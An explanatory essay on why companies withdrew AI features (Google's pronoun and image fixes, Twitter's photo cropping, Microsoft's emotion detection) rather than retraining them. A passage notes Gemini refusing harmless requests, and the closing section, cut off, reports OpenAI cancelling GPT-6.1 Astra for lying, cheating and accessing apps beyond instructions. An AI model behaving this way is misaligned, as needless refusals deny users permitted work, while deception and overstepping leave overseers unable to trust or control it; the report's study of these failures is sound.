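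The ban also removed suggestions that would have been safe, such as "her" when an earlier email had referred to the investor as "she". Using that context was hard in 2018. Agolo, whose software summarised business documents, told Reuters that its system could not always work out which pronoun went with which name. Better models can overcome that difficulty, but they still can't determine a gender that nobody has mentioned. Google could have suggested "them" in those cases, but neither account states whether the team tried it. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Google was still exploring ways to handle the bias in the model itself.

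### A correction that caused the next failure

Gemini began generating images in early February 2024, and Google paused its images of people about three weeks later. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by the executive who had recommended being conservative, explains that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems with earlier image generators. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want pictures of only one ethnic group, so Google tuned the feature to show a range of people.

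The tuning was meant to correct one bias, but it produced a different error because it did not account for requests where a range of people would be wrong. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" has specified what the person should look like, and a historical request can do so implicitly. Every pope has been a man, for example, so images of medieval popes should not include women. Gemini also became too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan's post doesn't make clear whether the tuning was further training or a set of instructions around the model, so we can't tell whether a training fix caused the failure.

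Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024). He promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

Google brought back images of people in August 2024, with the image model Imagen 3 in place of Imagen 2. Google's *New in Gemini* lists technical improvements, better test sets, red-teaming and clear product principles among the changes. Google offered the feature first to paying customers, in English, and did not allow realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

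Most of the published evidence concerns the older bias. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on the new model, describes a test that generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. The share of people with the lightest skin tones fell from 71% with Imagen 2 to 59% with Imagen 3, and the share who looked female rose from 30% to 36%. In another test, which used general requests for people, the share of prompts whose images all showed the same apparent gender fell from 50% to about 15%.

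The report gives much less detail about the failure that had led to the pause. Testers checked whether images matched requests, including requests for historical groups, and found that the model "matched user expected behavior". The report doesn't give the number of requests or a failure rate. The tests were of Imagen 3 itself, and the report warns that products built on the model may perform differently. Imagen 2 on its own had drawn mostly light-skinned people, so Gemini's overcorrection probably came from something Google added. A good result for Imagen 3 alone cannot show that Google had fixed that addition.

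Outside researchers have since built tests that could provide the missing numbers. *MMDT* (2025) prompts image models to draw historical groups and uses a classifier to identify the race and gender of the people shown. It calls the failure "overkill fairness". *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) offers a benchmark for diversity in generated images. Users still accuse Gemini of bias, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026), but their complaints can't show how often a model fails.

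### When opposite failures mean that no fix exists

Google never claimed that Gemini's fault was unfixable, but in February 2024 someone could plausibly have argued that it was. Earlier image generators had shown too narrow a range of people, and the correction had produced people who didn't fit the request. Every setting might have seemed bound to make one of these errors.

That would have been a mistake, because the two failures came from different requests. The narrow range was a problem when the user had not specified what kind of person to show, and the forced range was a problem when the user or the historical setting had. A model that can distinguish these requests can avoid both failures. With Smart Compose, both failures come from the same sentence. The investor in "I am meeting an investor next week" will sometimes be a man and sometimes a woman, and the model has no other information.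 A developer who sees one error replace another should therefore check whether the inputs differ in a way that a model could learn.

By this test, the ape labels look more like Gemini's images than like the pronouns. People and gorillas are visibly different, so a model can learn to tell them apart. It is still hard to prove that errors are rare enough, and Google had little reason to try, since few users miss the ape labels. An image generator that can't draw people, however, is much less useful. Google restored images of people while conceding that some would still be imperfect, a risk it had declined to take in Photos to label a few animals.

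## Twitter's image cropping: a measured bias and a decision to change the design

Twitter (now X) measured the bias in the software that cropped its users' photos and published the results and the code, whereas Google gave no error rates when it blocked words in Photos and Gmail. Twitter also argued that the software would do harm even if engineers could remove the bias, and during 2021 it began showing most photos uncropped.

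### How Twitter decided what to show

Twitter cropped photos in the timeline, the scrolling list of posts, to give them a consistent size and let users see more posts at a glance. At first it centred the crop on the most prominent face its software could find, or on the middle of the photo if there was none. Twitter explained in the 2018 post introducing a replacement that this software often missed faces and sometimes found faces that weren't there.

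The replacement predicted saliency, meaning how likely a person is to look at each part of a picture. Faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast attract the most attention. Twitter trained its model on data from eye trackers, which record where people's eyes rest. The best gaze-prediction networks were too slow to process every new photo as it arrived, so Twitter trained a smaller network to imitate them and removed parts that needed a lot of computation but added little accuracy.

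For each photo, the model gave a saliency score to every point on a grid. A fixed rule then trimmed either the width or the height, keeping the highest-scoring point in view. If the left and right halves had almost the same scores, the rule cropped to the centre instead. When two faces were too far apart to fit in the crop, it usually kept the face with the higher score, however small the difference.

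The gaze data used to train such models often comes from college students, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). If the students look at some faces more than others, the model will learn to favor those faces, much as a hiring model learns from managers' biased decisions.

### The complaints, and a test too small to settle them

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded large collages of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell (Höppner, 2020, *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*). Some users blamed McConnell's red tie. *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (PetaPixel, 2020) reports that Arcieri got the same result after swapping the ties' colours,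 but a different one after inverting the colours of the whole image. That suggests brightness or contrast played a part, but a few pictures can't establish a pattern.

Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*. It had never published that testing. On 1 October, Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) called this an oversight and described the method. Twitter had put two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. It compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women, with 200 trials per comparison.

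Two hundred trials are too few to find a moderate bias reliably. If the model favoured white faces over Black ones 54% of the time, the rate Twitter later measured, a test of this size would detect the bias only about one time in five by the usual 95% standard. It would detect a rate of 58%, the later figure for women over men, about six times in ten. So Twitter's statement that its analyses "haven't shown racial or gender bias" could be true even if the model had both biases.

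Twitter also promised in the October post to rely less on automated cropping and give users more control, so it had chosen the general direction of its fix before it measured any bias.

### What the larger test found

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who all worked at Twitter, ran a bigger version of the test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected 4,073 photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records many people's gender and ethnic group. They grouped the ethnicities into broader racial categories and dropped any group with fewer than 100 photos. That left 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

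For each of the six pairings of these groups, they joined a random photo from each group side by side and ran the model on the result, repeating this 10,000 times with new random draws. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means the model should favor each group half the time. The table shows the main results, with figures from the paper and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

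| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of pairs it won |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Twitter reported the first result as an "8% difference from demographic parity", but the gap between women and men was 16 points, with women winning 58% of the pairs and men 42%. The paper's formal measure divides the less favoured group's rate by the other group's, and counts a result as unequal if the ratio is 1 − *ε* or less, where *ε* is the tolerated gap. The ratio is 0.72 for men and women and 0.85 for Black and white people. If *ε* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the gender result would count as unequal but the overall racial result would not.

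Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but this covers only the randomness of drawing pairs from their own collection, and other photos might give different results. A rough calculation that treats the people in each group as a random sample gives a margin of about 4.5 points for the comparison between white and Black women and 2.8 points for men. With these margins, the bias towards white women is fairly secure, but the two-point result for men could be due to chance in whose photos were in the collection.

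Yee and colleagues also scored each photo separately and compared the highest scores. The model still favoured women over men, but its preference for white women over Black women shrank, and its preference among men reversed in favour of Black men. The racial bias therefore depended partly on putting the two photos into one image, and the model did not simply give white faces higher scores. This doesn't excuse the bias, since the complaints were about people who appeared together. The researchers suspected that contrast was involved but called their explanations suggestive, and they did not study whether the gaze recordings themselves were biased.

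They also tested a complaint that crops centred on women's bodies instead of their heads. They chose 100 tall photos of each gender in which the model had found more than one salient area. For both men and women, at most three of the 100 crops missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. They also found no sign that crops centred on bodies in a smaller test with ten photos of each gender, chosen because they showed bare skin.

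### What the audit of Twitter, Google and Apple added

The body-crop result did not hold for every kind of photo. For *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane collected 336 full-length photos of women standing in front of logo-covered walls at red-carpet events. Twitter's tool cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body, and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% between albums. The cause was similar to the one Yee and colleagues had found. The highest score often fell on a logo or an accessory, and the crop kept whatever part of the woman was beside it.

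Both results can be right, because the first test used a mixture of celebrity photos and the audit used the kind that had provoked complaints. Neither gives the rate for all photos on Twitter. But a developer who saw only the first result would have thought the problem was rare, when it was common in photos of women at awards ceremonies.

The audit also shows that Twitter could probably have avoided most of these bad crops by using a different model. Google's cropping tool cut off part of the face in only three of the 336 photos. Apple's tool doesn't let users set the shape of the crop, so Prabhu and colleagues combined its saliency scores with Twitter's cropping rule, and every crop included the face. They warn against concluding that the two tools are generally better than Twitter's, since they tested only one crop shape on seven albums.

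The results for race were less straightforward. Prabhu and colleagues built 3,000 tall images like Arcieri's, with a face at each end and white space between. The portraits came from a research collection with controlled lighting, clothing and expressions. The table shows their results for the four pairings of Black and white people, with 500 images in each.

| Pairing | Twitter: white / Black | Google: white / Black / neither | Apple: white / Black |
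|---|---|---|---|
| White woman, Black woman | 409 / 91 | 180 / 209 / 111 | 104 / 396 |
| White man, Black man | 294 / 206 | 128 / 265 / 107 | 137 / 363 |
| White woman, Black man | 448 / 52 | 99 / 299 / 102 | 111 / 389 |
| White man, Black woman | 244 / 256 | 193 / 196 / 111 | 115 / 385 |

Across all 2,000 images, Twitter's tool kept the white face 70% of the time and Apple's kept it 23% of the time. Google's kept the white face 30% of the time, the Black face 48% of the time, and the blank space in the middle the rest of the time. Given a white man and a white woman, Twitter's tool usually kept the woman, while Google's and Apple's usually kept the man. For the original picture of Obama and McConnell, Google's tool would have shown Obama, and Apple's gave its highest score to McConnell's tie.

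Three tools that did the same job had different biases, so automatic cropping does not have to favour white faces. That makes it more likely that retraining could have changed Twitter's bias, but showing that the bias was gone would have been much harder. The same Twitter model favoured white women over Black women in 57% of pairs in one study and 82% in the other. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes to the lighting, background or image shape could transform the results, and warned that a company could choose a test to get whatever answer it wanted. A retrained model that favoured each group in 50% of pairs on one set of photos might be far from 50% on another.

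### How a small difference in score becomes a large difference in who appears

Yee and colleagues blamed part of the disparity on the system always picking the option with the highest score. They called the resulting distortion "argmax bias", after "argmax", the mathematical term for this kind of selection.

In an invented example, faces in groups A and B have average saliency scores of 0.52 and 0.50. Each photo shows one person from each group, and only one fits in the crop. The scores vary independently from person to person and follow a bell curve. The table compares two ways of choosing which face to keep. The first always keeps the face with the higher score, as Twitter's system did. The second picks a face at random, with probability proportional to its score, so a face that scores 0.52 is chosen over one that scores 0.50 about 51% of the time.

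| Spread of scores within each group (standard deviation) | A appears, highest score wins | A appears, odds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 76% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 51% |

The average scores differ by only 4%, but when scores within each group are close together, group A appears in nearly all the photos. The method chooses the higher-scoring face however small the difference, so the bias in Twitter's scores may have been slight. If those scores also followed a bell curve, a difference in averages of about a seventh of a standard deviation would lead the method to choose white people in 54% of pairs.

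Repetition makes this worse. If 10,000 users post the same photo of two people who score 0.51 and 0.49, the first person appears in all 10,000 previews and the second in none. Popular photos get far more views, so the audience may come to connect an event with one person who was there and not with another. Yee and colleagues illustrate this with a collage of AI researchers in which many faces had nearly equal scores. Choosing the second-highest point would have moved the crop from the bottom half of the picture to the top. They left measuring the effect on audiences for later work.

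### Why equal rates would not have been enough

A developer could try to remove the measured gaps, for instance by penalising unequal results during training. Neither the paper nor Twitter's posts report an attempt to do this. Twitter argued that even perfect equality between the groups would not have solved the problem, because the software would still have decided how people appeared. On this view, a harm would remain even if the model made no errors.

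Part of Yee and colleagues' argument is that demographic parity measures only how often each group appears, and appearing isn't always good for a person. They ask the reader to imagine a photo of a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, first as software engineers and then as criminals. Appearing in the preview is an advantage in the first case and an insult in the second. A model could show each group half the time and still get both cases wrong. Similarly, a preview of a woman's body without her head can look like objectification even if a logo caused the crop, because the viewer sees only the crop.

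Developers trying to fix the model would also have to choose which groups to equalise. In the summer of 2021, Twitter released the model again and offered prizes to people who found further harms (Twitter, 2021). The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that it favoured young, slim, light-skinned faces, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web (2021) reports that other entrants found it sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and favoured Latin script over Arabic. A fix aimed at race and gender could have left all of these biases in place. However, this is a practical difficulty, and a better model might reduce several of them at once.

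The rest of the argument is a value judgment. Yee and colleagues reject the assumption that every photo has a best crop, or even an acceptable one, that software can predict from where people look. They think people should decide how to present themselves, especially on a network where posts can reach millions of viewers and often deal with sensitive subjects. Twitter likewise said that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

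The paper's measurements could not have proved or refuted that argument, which would have been just as strong if all the gaps had been zero. The paper includes no study of what users wanted, but calls for one. Twitter said that people liked the new display in tests, but gave no figures.

The judgment is open to challenge. Control goes to whoever posts the photo, who may not be the person in it. Madland's colleague would have had no more say over a crop Madland chose than over one chosen by software, though the colleague could at least have complained to Madland. Users can also deliberately crop people out. And if it were always wrong for software to decide how people appear, Twitter would have had to give up much more than cropping. Yee and colleagues accept that automatic cropping may suit settings with smaller audiences and less sensitive content.

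They also argued that a model cannot understand the context of a photo. That was true of a small network trained on eye movements. The argument is weaker now that models can read a caption and describe a scene, but the objection about who should decide does not depend on it.

### The alternatives

Yee and colleagues compared several replacements using rough ratings instead of experiments. Two of the replacements kept the saliency model and changed only how the system used the model's scores.

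Random selection would reduce argmax bias, as the invented example shows. But the same photo could get a different crop each time someone posted it, and some crops would show nothing of interest. If two faces each accounted for 30% of a photo's total saliency and the background for the other 40%, four crops in ten would centre on the background. Even if selection were fair on average, it could still crop someone out of a particular post.

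Averaging the high-scoring points avoids choosing between people, but the resulting crop sometimes shows neither of them. If a tall image has one face a tenth of the way down with a score of 0.51, and another nine-tenths of the way down with a score of 0.49, the weighted average falls 49% of the way down, in the blank space between them. Google's tool produced crops like this in the audit, though perhaps for a different reason.

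The other options involved the user, who could choose from a few high-scoring points or tap the part of the photo that mattered and let the software fit the crop to every screen. Both give the user control but add work that many people would find a nuisance for an ordinary snapshot. The two approaches could be combined by cropping automatically and asking the user to confirm only if the highest-scoring points were far apart. This would have spared most people the extra step while catching photos like Madland's, and it seems the strongest alternative to what Twitter did.

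Twitter mostly stopped cropping photos. Showing the whole photo needs no model and no extra work from the user, and it can't favour one person over another. It works badly only for very long or wide photos, which become tiny when shrunk to fit a screen. Yee and colleagues did not list retraining the model among the options.

### Showing photos whole

Twitter began testing uncropped photos on phones in March 2021. In May it began showing all phone users tall and wide photos in full, up to certain proportions, while its website still cropped them, according to MacRumors' *Twitter App for iOS Now Supports Larger Image Previews in Timeline* (2021). Users could now preview how a photo would look before they posted it. In September a spokesperson told Tech Brew that decommissioning the algorithm was still "a work in progress". The website stopped cropping image previews in November, according to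 Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021).

Twitter withdrew the crop in stages. It named no condition for bringing the crop back and presented the change as a design principle, so it seems to have intended the removal to be permanent.

Users lost little from the change. Many artists welcomed it, according to TechRadar's *Twitter rolls out full-size image preview*, though some people missed the "open for surprise" jokes, which relied on the crop to hide part of a picture. Twitter may have lost some clicks, because a cropped picture gives people a reason to open it. The timeline also showed fewer posts at a glance, and fitting more in had been one of the reasons for cropping.

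### Could Twitter afford this only because a substitute existed?

Twitter could display photos without predicting where people would look. When a developer withdraws a capability, users lose only the difference between its value and that of the best harmless substitute. For Twitter's users this loss was small, and those who disliked the crop benefited from the change. Even moderate evidence of harm was therefore enough to justify removing it.

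The case shows little about what training could have achieved, because Twitter could show the whole photo instead and had no need to find out whether a training fix would work. Twitter could have retrained the model on more varied gaze recordings, but that research would have been slow and uncertain. Gaze prediction is still sensitive to the choice of data. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) finds that models perform worse on eye-tracking datasets they were not trained on, and attributes this to technical differences between datasets, such as how strongly viewers favour the centre of an image.

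Twitter could show the whole image instead of cropping it because of how its product worked. Google and Apple offered cropping as a tool for other developers, whose apps may need pictures of a fixed shape, so they could not simply tell those developers to do the same. A search for "gorilla" in Google Photos has no equivalent substitute either, so the error rate matters much more there.

Engadget found that in November 2021 Twitter was still cropping photos in posts embedded on other websites and cutting the pictures attached to links to a fixed shape. It is unclear whether the saliency model still chose those crops. But if Twitter had acted only on the principle that people should decide, it would have had the same reason to give them control there, even though showing the whole picture was less convenient.

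## Microsoft's emotion detection: no agreed answer to train towards

For five years, Microsoft offered software meant to detect feelings. It withdrew the software in 2022, partly on the ground that scientists do not agree on what emotions are. Twitter's engineers could count how often their software kept one face and cut off another, but nobody can make a comparable count for software like Microsoft's, because nobody can observe a feeling directly.

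### What Azure Face claimed and what Microsoft withdrew

Azure Face is an online service that other companies build into their products. A customer's program sends it a picture, and the service returns data about each face it finds. Microsoft added emotion to those data in March 2017, according to its change log, *What's new in Azure Face*. The service gave a confidence score for each of several emotions, such as anger, contempt, fear and happiness. Microsoft's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quoted and disputed this claim in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the research.

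On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Anyone could still use the service to detect faces and report details such as blur, glasses and the angle of the head. Microsoft restricted facial recognition, which identifies people, to customers whose uses it had approved.

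Microsoft also kept the withdrawn features for its own accessibility products, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It has since relaxed part of the withdrawal. Microsoft's undated guide *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers with a responsible use can ask for them. Microsoft named no condition for bringing back emotion detection, so its removal looks permanent for outside customers.

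Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the decision in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022). She wrote that experts had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and whether the inferences hold across uses, regions and demographic groups. In its other announcement that day, Microsoft also cited the risk of misuse, such as stereotyping or unfairly denying someone a service. Fortune reported that companies had already used this kind of technology to monitor job applicants in interviews.

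The lack of an agreed definition of emotion is a weak reason on its own for not relying on training, since developers train chatbots to be polite without an agreed definition of politeness. The greater difficulty is that observers can't establish what someone else is feeling by judging it from the outside. Privacy is a separate problem, since an accurate detector would intrude more than an inaccurate one.

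### Why more pictures would not have helped

In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 pictures of people scowling. Of these people, 300 are angry and the other 700 are concentrating, confused or squinting at the sun. Raters who see only the faces label 900 of them angry. A model trained on those labels will learn to label every scowl angry. It will agree with the raters 90% of the time, but it will be right about what the people feel only 30% of the time. Collecting a million pictures in the same way would not change either figure.

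Suppose the developer somehow learns what each person felt and trains the model on that. The model will correctly learn that 30% of scowling people are angry. But if nothing else in the pictures distinguishes the angry people, it can't tell which ones they are. It will be right most often if it always answers "not angry", which misses all 300 angry people.

Training on raters' labels *r* for pictures *x* moves a model towards P(*r* | *x*), the probability that a rater would choose each label. A customer who wants to know the felt emotion *e* needs P(*e* | *x*). More data brings the model closer to the raters' labels but does not change the difference between those labels and the felt emotion. A hiring model trained on biased decisions has a related problem, but an employer can at least find out later how well a new recruit does the job.

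Raters also disagree with one another. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of expression videos, 1,242 people at a North American university chose the label that best described each video. Their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that even raters who agree perfectly may be labelling the wrong thing. What a speaker was asked to express, what listeners hear and what the speaker feels are three different things.

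Researchers who try to improve the labels face the same difficulty. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) relabelled a set of face pictures with mixtures of emotions instead of single ones, but the result was hard to check because "there is no ground-truth". The researchers asked people to move sliders to show how much of each emotion they perceived in a face. This is a reasonable check of how faces look to people, but it can't show what anyone in the pictures felt.

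An alternative is to ask people what they feel. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained speech models on observers' ratings of podcast clips, then compared the models' predictions with speakers' ratings of themselves, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On a set of unscripted monologues, one model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers seemed, and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings of how calm or excited they felt.

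Predictions of how positive or negative the speakers felt were better, at about 0.3. On the passages that seemed most personally significant to the speaker, one language model reached 0.8, although the same model had also judged which passages were significant. Further training on speakers' own ratings, taken from acted conversations, raised the best text model's score for positive and negative feeling only from 0.32 to 0.34 and cut the audio model's from 0.26 to 0.04. The study used voices and words, so it didn't test predictions from faces, but it shows that observers' labels can be good by their own standard and still be nearly useless as a guide to feelings.

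### How much a face gives away

Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They examined the common belief that six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a characteristic facial expression. Software could rely on that belief to detect anger only if people usually scowled when angry, people who scowled were usually angry, and both patterns held across situations and cultures.

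Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but not most of the time. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected facial expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that only three of 13 emotions had moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions.

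Most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion it is supposed to show. Without that figure, a customer cannot know how many people the software wrongly calls angry. Psychologists long took a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness, but people can produce one when they are unhappy. Among judo fighters who had just won, this smile depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

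Culture also affects how people read faces. People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, though Western researchers expected it to mean fear. The strongest evidence for universal expressions comes from experiments that give people a short list of emotions to choose from. When people can use their own words, much of the agreement disappears.

Barrett and colleagues also found no measure of the body or brain that reliably identifies an emotion. Studies therefore compare faces with someone's judgement of the emotion, usually the participant's own, and the accuracy they report is agreement with that judgement. In 2019, three years before Microsoft withdrew the feature, Barrett and colleagues told technology companies that their products detect "facial movements, not emotional expressions". Microsoft's doubts about regions and groups closely match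 the review's findings. Microsoft did not name the experts it had consulted.

Other emotion researchers thought the review had tested too simple a theory. In *Mapping the Passions*, printed in the same issue, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues argued that people experience many more than six kinds of emotion, and that a test of six stock expressions does not cover everything a face can reveal. Later work partly supports them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different emotional experiences.

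In *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), Simhon, Meiran and colleagues showed 110 Israeli students short videos chosen to evoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no particular emotion. They filmed the students' faces with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras, which can pick up movement and changes in blood flow and temperature. A classifier identified the right category out of five 44% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers concluded that faces carry more specific information than whether a person feels good or bad, calm or excited. But the classifier was still wrong more than half the time, even with the students' heads on a chin rest and with two cameras that most products don't have.

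Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 Dutch speakers recalling times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Nine emotions had a distinct pattern of facial movements. Another eight formed pairs that shared a pattern; for example, participants raised their eyebrows for both hope and inspiration. The remaining five, including admiration, had none. These patterns are averages from hand-picked moments, so software judging one picture of one person would do worse.

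The critics have good evidence that observers can learn something from a face. That evidence falls well short of justifying what Azure Face offered, which was a score for each emotion from a picture of anyone, anywhere. Inferring particular emotions from facial movements still raises "complicated questions about validity", according to *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026). Microsoft was therefore right that more labelled faces would not have fixed the product, but other kinds of data might produce a better one. Barrett and colleagues recommend following individuals through many situations and recording their voices, posture, bodily changes and surroundings along with their faces. This is the most promising technical fix, but it would make the product far more intrusive and so strengthen Microsoft's privacy objection.

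### Faults that Microsoft could measure

Microsoft treated other failures of its face and speech software as ordinary faults. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft broadened its training data and reported in its change log that the gender feature improved "significantly" in May 2018. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. This is a large improvement, but they used the same photographs, so it doesn't show how well the fix worked on other faces.

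Speech recognition had a similar gap. The standard measure, the word error rate, is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five companies' software on interviews with Black and white Americans. Microsoft's had an error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and the other four did worse for both groups.

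Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not covered enough varieties of speech. It hired an expert in how speech varies between communities and set out to collect more data. Its 2022 post describes this as a model for later repairs but gives no error rates from afterward, so it doesn't show how far the gap closed.

| Task | How to find the correct answer | First measured error rates | After the repair |
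|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photograph | Ask the person | 20.8% for darker-skinned women, 0% for lighter-skinned men | 1.5% for darker-skinned women |
| Words from a recording | Listen again, or ask the speaker | 27% for Black speakers, 15% for white speakers | Not given in Microsoft's post |
| Emotion from a photograph | No agreed method | None that measures feelings directly | No repair announced |

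Transcribers make mistakes too, particularly with dialects they don't know. But speakers can usually say which words they used, and other listeners can replay the recording, so when a model's output differs from a transcript, someone can find out which is wrong, correct the data and measure the error again. When a model's label for an emotion differs from a rater's, looking at the face again can't settle which is right. The person's own account is the best evidence available, but it may be mistaken.

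Microsoft's explanation doesn't fit gender classification well, because the company retired the feature even though it had an answer it could check and a repair that worked. Smiles, hair and makeup are even easier to check, because they are visible in the picture. The risk of misuse can explain why Microsoft withdrew these features, but invalid labels can't. For example, a customer could use an accurate gender classifier to discriminate. Only the withdrawal of emotion detection is evidence about what training cannot fix.

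### Why keep it in an app for blind people?

If software can't tell what people feel from their faces, it is odd to offer it to people who can't see those faces and so can't check its answers. Microsoft's announcement didn't explain this. It said only that the withdrawn features could be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios".

A better defence is that a blind person may want to know what sighted people notice in conversation, such as whether a friend is smiling or frowning. Raters' labels are the right ones to train on for this purpose, because they record how a face looks to other people. In the example of the 1,000 scowls, "looks angry" matches what observers would say 90% of the time, while "is angry" is true 30% of the time. The app's wording therefore matters a great deal, but Microsoft did not state in either of its June 2022 announcements how Seeing AI phrases its descriptions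 or how often they are wrong.

Mistakes also have smaller consequences. A job applicant whom software labels hostile may lose the job without learning why, while someone using Seeing AI can ask the friend what is wrong. The loss of privacy is smaller too, since a sighted person would have seen the expression anyway, though the friend has not agreed to the analysis. These reasons support an exception for an app that describes expressions and leaves their meaning to the user, but not for one that identifies what people feel.

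Microsoft could have offered the same change to everyone by renaming its emotion scores as descriptions of how a face looks, which would have corrected the label without retraining the model. But an employer could still have treated a high anger score as evidence that an applicant was angry, and Microsoft has much less control over other companies' products than over its own app.

The withdrawal also left Microsoft free to infer emotions in other systems. Andrew McStay, who studies the technology, noted in Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. Microsoft promised careful analysis for other systems. McStay pointed to a 2020 Microsoft patent for scoring meetings using signs such as participants' facial expressions and behaviour, and suspected that dropping a faulty product had been "an easy win". McStay wanted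 the company to stop all such work, arguing that people have a right to mental integrity however accurate the software is.

### The European ban

When Microsoft made its decision, drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion inference at work and in education as high-risk, according to Emotional AI. Since 2 February 2025, the final law has banned selling or using AI in the EU to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2025, breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

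The Act's preamble lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse. This reason would still apply if the technology became accurate.

The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that judges emotion from the text of an email. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so it allows a system that checks whether a driver is falling asleep. It also allows a system to detect a smile, but not to infer a feeling from it, the distinction that matters for Seeing AI. The Act classes most other emotion recognition, such as a shop's analysis of its customers' faces, as high-risk and regulates it without banning it.

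The medical exception has the same problem as Microsoft's exception for accessibility. A method that misreads faces in an office will also misread them in a clinic, where a mistake could affect someone's treatment. The exception makes most sense for systems that predict something doctors can check independently, such as whether a patient later relapses, because those systems have a correct answer to train towards.

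## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release cancelled for deception and overstepping

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had got worse at keeping to users' instructions and at reporting accurately what it had done. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as files, websites and accounts. Unlike an emotion label, which nobody can check by looking at the face again, an agent's work leaves a record that a tester can compare with the user's instructions and with the agent's own account.

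### What OpenAI announced and what it left out

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Kanchwala, the new model would power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal report and describes the expected improvement as major, especially in handling tasks without human help.

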